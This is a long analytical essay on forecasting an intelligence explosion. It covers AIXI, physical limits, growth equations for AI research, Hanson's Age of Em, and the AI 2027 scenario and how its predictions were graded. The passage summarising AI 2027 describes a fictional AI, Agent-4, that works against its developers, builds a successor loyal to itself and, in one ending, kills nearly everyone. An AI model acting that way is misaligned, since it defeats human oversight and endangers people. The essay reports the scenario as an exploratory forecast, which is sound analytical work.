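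AIXI starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a number called a reward. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. It treats every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards as a hypothesis about the world. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. As evidence comes in, AIXI drops the programs whose predictions were wrong. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the remaining programs according to their weights. It explores its surroundings when it expects the information to increase its later reward.

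Hutter and Shane Legg used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is its expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score, but it does not do best in every environment. A program written for chess, for example, will beat AIXI at chess until AIXI has learned the game. AIXI also cannot use today's observations to choose between two hypotheses that predict the same observations until tomorrow.

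No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every program, including those that never finish, and no general method can identify these. Some approximations improve with more computing power, but the simplest need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. The intelligence score cannot be computed either, so nobody can measure how far humans or present AI systems fall below this upper bound. Critics object that average performance over all computable worlds may matter little in the one we live in.

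Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between this theory and present AI practice. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own for an engineer to build a modern engine. They give some theoretical arguments that present training methods could lead to superintelligence, but call them incomplete and inconclusive. They add that someone may build a superintelligence before researchers close the gap.

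They also list six kinds of limit, shown here with an example of what each would exclude:

| Kind of limit | What it covers | Example of something it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, Landauer's bound, Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound on how much information a finite space with finite energy can hold | A question to Mars and an answer back within five minutes |
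| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough have to run at the world's own pace | Learning a drug's ten-year effects in one year, if no simulation is good enough |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy, and making others takes time and resources | Building a city in an instant |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements | A detailed weather forecast for a particular day next year |
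| Complexity | Some problems need too many steps in the worst case | Solving every large case of Succinct Circuit Value |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem | A method that tells, for every program, whether it will ever stop |

Some of these limits are much more restrictive than others. Bremermann's limit for one kilogram of matter is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second. With the Sun's whole output, irreversible computers at 300 K could erase only about a thousandth as many bits per second, so they would run out of energy long before they reached Bremermann's limit.

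Genewein and colleagues warn that the limits "do not easily allow for making predictions" about particular abilities, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. Complexity is an especially poor guide because its bounds often apply to worst cases. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the structures of many natural proteins accurately without having to solve every conceivable case, even though one sceptic of a sudden takeoff had used protein folding as an example of a problem too complex for a superintelligence to solve quickly.

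### The space between the bounds

These limits are enough to refute the strictest version of the event horizon thesis. We have very good reason to think that Bostrom's wave of colonisation, if it happens, will not travel faster than light. Physics may change, as it did after Michelson declared its main laws settled, but Nielsen's standard requires only that some outcomes be more likely than others, and a century of tests makes the light-speed limit very likely to hold.

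These limits exclude very little that matters to politics or daily life. People want to know whether they will have work, who will govern them and whether humanity will survive. A world without people obeys the same physical laws as one in which they flourish, so the laws give no reason to expect either outcome. The limits also allow an enormous range of economies. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. The Sun gives off roughly 2 × 10^13 times as much, and other stars could supply more.

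Limits are more informative when we know a superintelligence's goal. If it wants to do as many calculations as possible, Landauer's bound suggests that it will value energy and low temperatures. The bound may be irrelevant to the choices of a superintelligence with a different goal.

More's constraint, that even a very fast mind has to wait for its experiments, probably matters most in the early years. It applies from the first day, because a laboratory has to wait for its cells to grow, whereas a civilisation may need centuries to approach the limits of a star's energy. How much this slows progress depends on how many experiments a superintelligence can replace with simulation or better reasoning, and that number can't be derived from any law of physics.

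## Equations for the speed of the transition

A forecaster needs a growth equation to estimate how soon anyone will approach the physical limits, and some growth equations give an infinite value at a finite date. Sandberg complains that people have dismissed the Singularity as unphysical for this reason, as if it required something to become infinite.

### How an equation reaches infinity

Let A be a quantity that grows, such as a population or the efficiency of software. In exponential growth, A increases by the same percentage every year. Suppose instead that its growth rate rises as A rises:

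dA/dt = kA^(1+e),

where k and e are positive constants. The growth rate is then kA^e. If A starts at A₀ and g is its initial growth rate, the solution is

A(t) = A₀(1 − egt)^(−1/e).

The bracket falls to zero at t = 1/(eg), and A becomes infinite, which is called a finite-time singularity. With initial growth of 3 per cent a year, it occurs after 33 years if e is 1 and after 67 years if e is 0.5. If e is 0, growth is exponential and the singularity never occurs.

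Adding up the doubling times gives the same result. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^e, so the next doubling takes less time. With e = 1 and g = 3 per cent, A doubles after 16.7 years, again after another 8.3, then after another 4.2, and so on. The sum of these infinitely many intervals is 33.3 years.

In this example A reaches ten times its starting value after 30 years and a hundred times after 33. It reaches a million times about 18 minutes before the equation makes it infinite. Nobody can build a factory or train a worker in 18 minutes, so some delay that the equation ignores must slow growth before then. The infinity marks where the equation stops applying and is not a forecast. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure whether anyone working on such models believes the quantity will really become infinite. He compares the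 models to those in physics, where a singularity shows that some new behaviour must take over.

Some economists have drawn the opposite conclusion and ruled out any equation that ever gives an infinite value. They also ruled out equations in which knowledge begins from nothing at a finite date in the past. Only exponential growth passes both tests. Sandberg objects that this requires a highly simplified model to hold for all time. Exponential growth would fail that requirement too, because even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light can reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually exceeds.

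Growth can also keep speeding up without reaching infinity in finite time. In Ord's example, dA/dt = A log A, each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. The doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and their sum has no limit, whereas 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on adds up to 2. The usual equation leaves out this kind of growth, so a forecaster who uses it will find a singularity whenever growth is faster than exponential.

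Ord also emphasises the generation time, the time one AI system takes to produce the next. A singularity requires this time to shrink towards zero. If it stays at three months, only four generations fit into a year, and four finite improvements give a finite result, however large each one is. He expects a period of accelerating progress to end when developers can't shorten the generation time any further.

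### The curve that diverged on 13 November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published such an equation in *Science*. They had fitted it to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. Their formula for the population N in year t was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The equation gives an infinite population when t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday, with a stated uncertainty of 5.5 years either way. In the notation above, e is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so each doubling of the population roughly doubled its growth rate.

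The date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The curve compares with the actual population as follows:

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years after publication, the population was larger than the curve predicted. The curve overtook the actual population in the mid-1990s, and by 2020 it predicted more than three times as many people as there were.

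The failure was visible much earlier in the growth rates. In the early 1960s the population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, faster than the curve's 1.5 per cent. Actual growth then began to slow while the curve's growth rate kept rising, and the two rates crossed in the mid-1970s. By 2020 the population was growing by about 1 per cent a year and the curve by 14 per cent. Someone who checked only the population totals would have thought the forecast was doing well for two decades after the actual growth rate had stopped rising.

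A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg reviews, shows what that mechanism may have been. Kremer assumed that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, since more people have more ideas. He also assumed that income per person stays at subsistence level, so better technology supports more people instead of making anyone richer. These assumptions make population growth proportional to the square of the population, which is the equation above with e = 1.

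The second assumption failed in the twentieth century. Incomes rose far above subsistence, and as people became richer and better educated they had fewer children. Technology continued to improve, but extra output no longer increased the population at the old rate. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen interprets this as parents investing more in each child, which could let knowledge keep growing in a different way.

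The link between output and births held for almost all of the two thousand years of data, so the curve's good fit did not show that the link would later break. A model of AI progress relies on a similar link between better AI and more research, for which there is a much shorter record.

### Research that feeds on itself

Recent models of this link often start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a given computer can do with it, and let R be the amount of research effort. Apart from a constant, the equation is

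dA/dt = A^(1−b) R^l.

The number b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If b is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples. The number l measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If l is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 per cent, because some duplicate others' work or wait for it.

If a fixed number of people do the research, progress slows for any b above zero. Hanson's objection in 1998, that research tasks get harder as the easy gains run out, amounts to saying that b is above zero. But AI systems that do research also change R. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If R is proportional to A, the equation becomes

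dA/dt ∝ A^(1+l−b),

which is the earlier equation with e = l − b. Growth speeds up if l is greater than b, or in other words if r = l/b is greater than 1. This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times A doubles when cumulative research input doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + l − b, which also exceeds 1 exactly when l is greater than b.)

If l = 0.6 and b = 0.5, then r is 1.2 and e is 0.1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7 per cent. Each doubling takes 93.3 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15, times as long as the first.

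If l falls to 0.45 and b stays the same, r is 0.9 and growth slows by about 3 per cent with each doubling. The table compares these cases and the borderline between them, assuming that the first doubling takes one year in each.

| | l = 0.6 | l = 0.5 | l = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Gain in speed from twice the researchers | 52% | 41% | 37% |
| Time for 2 doublings | 1.93 years | 2 years | 2.04 years |
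| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 7.5 years | 10 years | 11.7 years |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 11.2 years | 20 years | 28.4 years |
| Time for infinitely many | 14.9 years | never | never |

The equation therefore gives a singularity if twice as many researchers work 52 per cent faster, but not if they work only 37 per cent faster. No AI company has published a measurement precise enough to distinguish these cases. Watching the process would not help much at first, because the two cases differ by only about five weeks after two doublings.

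Even an exact value of r would not determine the speed, because the ratio of l to b determines only whether growth speeds up. How quickly it does so depends on the difference between them, e. With l = 0.3 and b = 0.25, r is still 1.2, but e is only 0.05 and the total time rises to about 29 times the length of the first doubling.

### What the estimates say about r

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, rely on an estimate that r for AI software is about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If l is 0.6, each doubling takes nearly twice as long as the last when r is 0.4, whereas infinitely many doublings take about four times as long as the first when r is 3.6. They therefore put the chance that software improvements alone would produce accelerating progress at only about 50 per cent.

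They expect acceleration to be more likely if AI also improves hardware. Each doubling of research inputs for computer chips has produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. They estimate a 75 per cent chance of acceleration if AI automates research on both software and chip technology. If robots also build the chip factories, the chance rises to about 90 per cent, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

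The hardware loops are more likely to accelerate but slower to start. Training a leading AI model takes about three months, fitting a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. An explosion that depended on factories would therefore probably give people more warning than one that depended on software alone.

Davidson and colleagues also estimate that software could improve by about 13 powers of ten, or about 43 doublings, before reaching effective physical limits. By the time software reached this ceiling in the case with l = 0.6 and b = 0.5, its growth would be about 20 times as fast as at the start. This speed-up would be enormous but finite, and r would probably fall below 1 well before the ceiling as improvements became scarce.

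In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a faster transition. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about 18 months.

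The simple equation shows that the speed of the transition depends heavily on factors other than r. Growth becomes ten times as fast after 0.9/(eg) years. If software efficiency initially triples every year, g is about 1.1. With e = 0.1, as in the worked case, the tenfold speed-up takes about eight years. For it to take 18 months, e must be about 0.55, or automation must immediately produce a large jump in speed. Such a jump is possible. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's present computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies now employ.

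### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have given. One of his reasons for doubting such growth is that good ideas become harder to find. By 2014 the semiconductor industry needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of chips about every two years.

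This is good evidence that b is above zero, but it does not show that r is below 1. An 18-fold increase is slightly more than four doublings of research effort. Chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If chips could have designed their own successors with no other delays, an r of 5 would have been more than enough for acceleration. Acceleration depends on whether research effort grows faster than problems get harder, and the evidence on this is much less clear for software than for chips.

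Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting. If intelligence behaves the same way, even explosive growth in hardware and software might make machines only gradually smarter. One difficulty with this argument is that intelligence has no natural unit. Each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the ratio of a chess player's expected score to a fixed opponent's by ten, so progress that is linear in Elo points is exponential in that ratio. The feedback loop depends on how much a given gain adds to research, which neither scale measures.

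Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats this as a question about the returns from reinvesting intelligence in making more of it. He doubts that the history of science can answer it, because the number of scientists has grown while their brains have stayed much the same, and a thousand more researchers may be a poor substitute for one who is much smarter. He looks instead at human evolution, in which natural selection took a few million years to produce brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. He sees no sign that the later improvements took far longer than the earlier ones, which suggests that the returns to better brains did not fall steeply over that range. But this is a single case, and natural selection works very differently from a research laboratory.

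When A measures efficiency, the models account for more minds but not better ones, because an improvement lets a company run more copies of the same researcher. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming smarter whenever that was more productive. But the bound holds only if the equations are right about everything else that research needs.

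Thorstad's other arguments concern bottlenecks and physical resources. If one essential part of a process is hard to improve, it eventually limits the speed of the whole process. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they say that sustained hyperbolic growth, the kind that ends in a singularity, is a strong assumption. They note that in natural systems friction usually bends such a curve into an S-shape long before the singularity, but add that nobody knows when that would happen in automated AI research. So Thorstad's case is strongest against growth that continues through many powers of ten. It does less to rule out a shorter burst in which AI progress becomes five or ten times as fast, which might be enough to produce a superintelligence.

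### Whether computing power sets the pace

AI researchers test ideas by running computer experiments, which take up a large part of the industry's resources. By one estimate, only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and most of the rest went on experiments. If every experiment needs a fixed number of chips, a hundred times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

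More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Whether this is enough to keep the loop going depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can test an idea on a small model and correctly predict how it will work on a large one, experiments need less compute as software improves, and the loop can continue. If they have to test each idea at close to the size of the latest models, the compute needed for an experiment rises as fast as those models grow. In that case, according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion. They call the evidence mixed. Small experiments can mislead, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and AI systems might find better ways of doing so.

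A related problem is that some improvements pay off only with large amounts of computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where T is the computing power used for training. While A is below T, better software raises capability in proportion. Once A passes T, capability stays at T² until T increases. They cite evidence that past progress in software did favour large models, though less strongly than in this example. If so, estimates of r from a period when companies were rapidly buying more chips may be too high for a period when they are not.

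Partial automation can cause a similar stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes that each take half of the computing time. If AI cuts the time for one of them to almost nothing and leaves the other unchanged, overall efficiency can at most double. They call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI works through the tasks it is good at, then slows when the remaining tasks take up most of the time. They think AI will probably help most where it can check results easily, such as in making existing code run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

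Bottlenecks can also ease as better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. This economic loop may keep progress accelerating when software improvements alone would not. It is slower than the software loop, and people can interrupt it. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How strong the loop is now

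Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration with no growth in the number of people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the process accelerates if the product is greater than 1:

- the returns to research, r
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 per cent
- the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

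Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Past data imply that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They take r to be 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. To sustain itself, the loop then has to turn a doubling of efficiency into a doubling of research effort, which requires each point on the index to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

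The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to software engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that a more recent model makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about half, which is too little to sustain the loop. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

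The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the staff's own impressions. A survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would mean only about 4 per cent per point. Engineering is only part of research, so faster engineers do not speed up the whole process by the same amount.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency across the whole process of building a model improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still triple each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent implied by Anthropic's survey. But research inputs may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal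 coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The calculation is thus better evidence about what to measure than about whether the industry has passed the threshold. Two of the researchers behind it work at METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. In a note published there (METR, 2026), they describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because they found no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck. The feedback also appears to be strengthening, since recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. Chan and colleagues likewise write that AI's contribution has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

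AI companies could narrow the uncertainty without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how quickly their software is becoming more efficient. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would give a rough value for l and show whether staff or computing power is limiting progress.

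### Rates without purposes

All these equations describe rates. They can show, under stated assumptions, whether a feedback loop would fade or make progress ten times as fast within a certain time. If AI progress became ten times as fast, AI would advance as much during a three-month safety test as it now does in two and a half years. A company or government that thought this likely could shorten its tests or require developers to wait for the results.

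The equations do not describe what anyone does with the capability. The variable A has the same value whether the owner of a million AI researchers uses them to study cancer or to design weapons, and whether or not they do what the owner wants. The timeline model behind the scenario *AI 2027* is of the same kind, so the scenario's political decisions and the goals of its AI systems had to come from outside the model.

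Predicting the effect on the economy requires a separate assumption. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve software, from broad ones, which are useful elsewhere. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, because a program can quickly check whether new code runs faster, while a new drug or a business plan takes much longer to test. Mathematics and programming might then advance extremely fast while medicine and construction changed at closer to their usual pace.

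The equations also assume that the effort put back into research follows automatically from earlier progress. In practice, companies decide how to divide their chips between AI research and renting to customers, and governments can restrict either use. Similarly, von Foerster's population formula had no variable for parents' decisions to have fewer children.

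## Detailed scenarios and how they have fared

Growth equations leave out what people and AI systems decide to do, so scenario writers have to include those decisions themselves. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of 2022 to 2026. He wrote an account of 2022, assumed it had all happened, used it as the basis for 2023, and continued in this way to 2026. He said that most storytellers instead start with an ending and arrange events to reach it.

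Writing a scenario in detail exposes gaps in the author's thinking. Someone who writes that a company runs 300,000 AI researchers has to say which chips they run on and where the electricity comes from, and the answer may contradict an earlier page. Kokotajlo wrote that the work made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". At several points he kept a development that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of anything better.

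Detail also helps others find errors. Readers can check Kokotajlo's claim that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, whereas the claim that AI will change everything is too vague to check. A reader who rejects a scenario's ending can also name the step where the story goes wrong.

### Hanson's world of copied minds

Technologists had often told Hanson that people can envision future technologies but not their social consequences. He wrote *The Age of Em* (2016) to prove them wrong. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that he wanted to demonstrate that one can say a lot about a concrete scenario "if you worked it out carefully".

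An em is a computer emulation of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell processes signals, and run the model on a fast computer. If this worked, the em would remember, reason and want things much as the original person did, and its owner could copy it like any other program.

Hanson chose this technology because it lets him keep using what economists and psychologists know about people. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague and critic, summarized the argument for Econlib (2016): humans typically do a certain thing in a certain situation, and ems are copies of humans, so ems will typically do it too. Hanson also tries to keep his wishes out of the forecast. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says he looks first for what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to avoid it.

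Wages show how the method works. If the hardware for one em costs a dollar an hour and employers pay programmers thirty, someone can profit by running another copy of a good programmer, and copying will continue until competition pushes the wage close to a dollar. This is ordinary supply and demand, except that the supply of workers can grow almost without limit. Further conclusions follow from the same starting point. According to the website of *The Age of Em*, most ems would be temporary copies that exist for one short task, and most would have a subjective age of 50 or more, near their peak productivity. Ordinary humans could no longer earn a living by working, but those who owned property would share in the growth.

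To estimate how fast this economy would grow, Hanson looks at earlier eras. The foraging economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 1,000, and the industrial economy about every 15. Growth therefore became about 250 times as fast with farming, and about 67 times as fast again with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson suggests a doubling time of less than a month and an era that lasts only a year or two, but two earlier jumps are weak evidence for either figure.

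The main objection to the project is that the era would be short. Hanson reports in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that many readers expect AI of the usual kind to follow the first ems within hours, which would leave hardly any age of em to describe. He replies that at past rates of progress the usual kind of AI should take centuries, while ems look likely to be ready sooner. Even a short era could also contain a lot of change. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in one year and 17-million-fold in two. A typical em in the book runs at about a thousand times human speed, so it would experience about a thousand years in the first year alone.

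Even so, the method stops working when the em era ends. Bayesian Investor's 2016 review of *The Age of Em* calls the book too conservative to deal with later periods, in which stranger minds may dominate. In Vinge's terms, ems are only weakly superhuman, because they are faster and more numerous than people but not different in kind. Some critics think that even this would make their society impossible for us to predict. Hanson answers that if this were so, social scientists would be worse at predicting people cleverer than themselves, which he believes is false. His reply is fair for copies of human minds, but it doesn't help with minds of another design.

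In a second Econlib post, Caplan argues that everything depends on whose brains people copy, and that no standard academic theory can settle that question. He expects people to copy the most robot-like humans and treat the copies as slaves, in which case at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would be wrong. One mistaken assumption in a scenario can therefore undermine hundreds of conclusions drawn from it.

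Hanson thought most of his predictions would survive the criticism, and challenged Caplan to test five pages chosen at random. *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, gives the result. Hanson predicted that most ems might live in a few enormous cities, so that cities and nations would merge. Caplan, whose comments also appeared on Econlib, asked why virtual beings would need to live near one another, and doubted that nations would merge in an age lasting a couple of years. Sandberg, in his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, expected the book to become a classic, largely because it contains so much to disagree with.

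The assumption that brain emulations, or ems, would come first has fared badly. By late 2026 nobody had emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's, while AI companies relied on ordinary AI systems for much of their programming. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson claims expertise about what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change, and less about how likely that is. His conclusions about em society could still be right, but they matter less if other kinds of AI arrive first.

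### AI 2027

Kokotajlo had meant to continue his 2021 story past 2026, but instead he joined OpenAI, where he could speculate less freely in public. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel after leaving the company in 2024. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published the result, *AI 2027*, in April 2025.

AI 2027 was also written period by period, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until it reached an ending. That draft was then thrown away and the whole process repeated. The scenario draws on trends in computing power and test scores, comments from more than a hundred people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems and decide what each does next.

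The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. In March 2027 it has a system that does the work of the best human programmers, faster and more cheaply. By September its AI researchers are improving algorithms about 50 times as fast as humans would, and in December the company reaches superintelligence. The authors dated each stage by estimating how long it would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortening the estimate to account for AI's help. A stage that would take people four years takes about a month at 50 times the speed.

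In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and somebody leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the system, and the scenario has a different ending for each choice. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company isolates Agent-4 and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Humans survive, and a small committee holds enormous power.

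The authors acknowledge that much of this is guesswork. They call predicting such a year "an impossible task" and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. Their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026, because until then they could mostly extend existing trends. After that, the AI systems themselves begin to affect the trends. The authors thought the progress they describe in 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking as little as ten weeks or as long as five years.

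When AI 2027 came out, its authors' single most likely year for AI as capable as people was 2027, but their median dates were somewhat later. If 2027 has a 15 per cent chance and the remaining probability is spread over many later years, each with a smaller chance, 2027 is the most likely year even though the event will probably come after it. Many readers nevertheless took the title as the date the authors expected.

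AI 2027 acknowledges that its account from October 2027 onwards is a guess at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It would have been safer to predict only that such a system would find some way to win, but the story would then have lost much of its value. Naming specific moves also gave a clearer picture of who could stop whom, and when. Readers therefore have less reason to believe these moves than any other part of the scenario.

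### Twenty likely steps make an unlikely story

If a story has twenty steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. At 95 per cent a step, it is about 36 per cent. This is why Muehlhauser and Salamon declined to tell detailed stories about the future.

Detail tends to make a scenario more convincing, even though adding it cannot make the scenario more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event includes the first, so it cannot be more likely, yet the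 second group's estimate was more than three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and people find a story easier to believe when it includes reasons.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo acknowledges that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that anyone who writes one is certain to get many things wrong. He defends a scenario as one sample from the range of possible futures, not a prediction that every detail will come true.

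Card players learn from samples of this kind. There are about 635 billion possible bridge hands, so any particular hand is almost impossible to predict. But someone who deals a few dozen will notice that most contain a suit with five or more cards, and that hands with thirteen cards of one suit don't turn up. Samples are useful for the features that many of them share. Likewise, an outcome may be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. If a story in which people lose control of AI has a 12 per cent chance, and nine alternative stories with the same outcome have a 5 per cent chance each, the outcome has a 57 per cent chance.

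The defence has two weaknesses. First, a single scenario reveals very little about the range of possible futures, and few authors publish more than one or two. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they share every event up to October 2027. *AI 2027* also offered prizes for rival scenarios, which helps only if the rivals start from different assumptions. Second, some steps in a scenario matter more than others. If the name of the company or the month of a leak is wrong, nothing else has to change. But if the ending requires AI systems to take over AI research, every scenario with that ending needs the same step, and any doubt about it makes them all less likely.

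### How the 2021 scenario turned out

Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge quickly from *What 2026 looks like*. He asked anyone who later criticized him for this to produce their own scenario from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader extracted 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and scored them on a scale that Arb, a research firm, had developed to grade futurists. A prediction gets 2 points if it is clearly right, 1 if it is ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it is clearly wrong. It also gets a difficulty rating, from 1 for something already widely known to 5 for something no trend pointed to.

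| Year predicted | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

More than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that companies would earn back the cost of training their models within about a year, and he put the largest training run of 2024 at roughly the right size. He wrongly expected enthusiasm to fade in 2024 and new factories to ease the chip shortage. The scorer had the impression that he predicted technical matters better than their effects on society.

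The scoring was rough, done in about an hour and mostly by intuition. The scorer changed several marks after comments from Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. But the scorer had no part in the original forecast, so the scoring was still more independent than most such exercises.

Kokotajlo reviewed his essay with Collier in 2026 and conceded that his predictions about propaganda had been largely wrong. He had expected AI to split the internet into separate territories, each with its own censorship, but it had split far less than that. He had also expected developers to produce capable assistants by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. The assistants came at about the time he expected, but developers trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. He thought he had been too cautious about chatbot use, predicting hundreds of millions of users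 when he now counted billions.

This is an impressive record for a forecast made in 2021, but we should discount it somewhat. Many people have published visions of the 2020s, and readers are more likely to remember and score the ones that proved accurate. We also can't tell from one success whether it came from skill or luck, and Kokotajlo says he was lucky with some of the exact years.

### Grading AI 2027

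Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on 12 February 2026. For each measurable prediction, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. If a test score took twelve months to reach instead of the predicted six, the pace would be 50 per cent. They concluded that overall progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

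The overall figure depends on the averaging method. A simple average of the fifteen predictions gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. But seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which grew mostly as forecast and which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider less informative about timing than capability. They therefore preferred to group the predictions by subject and average the groups, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent. They were grading their own predictions, but they chose the less flattering result and published a spreadsheet that others can check.

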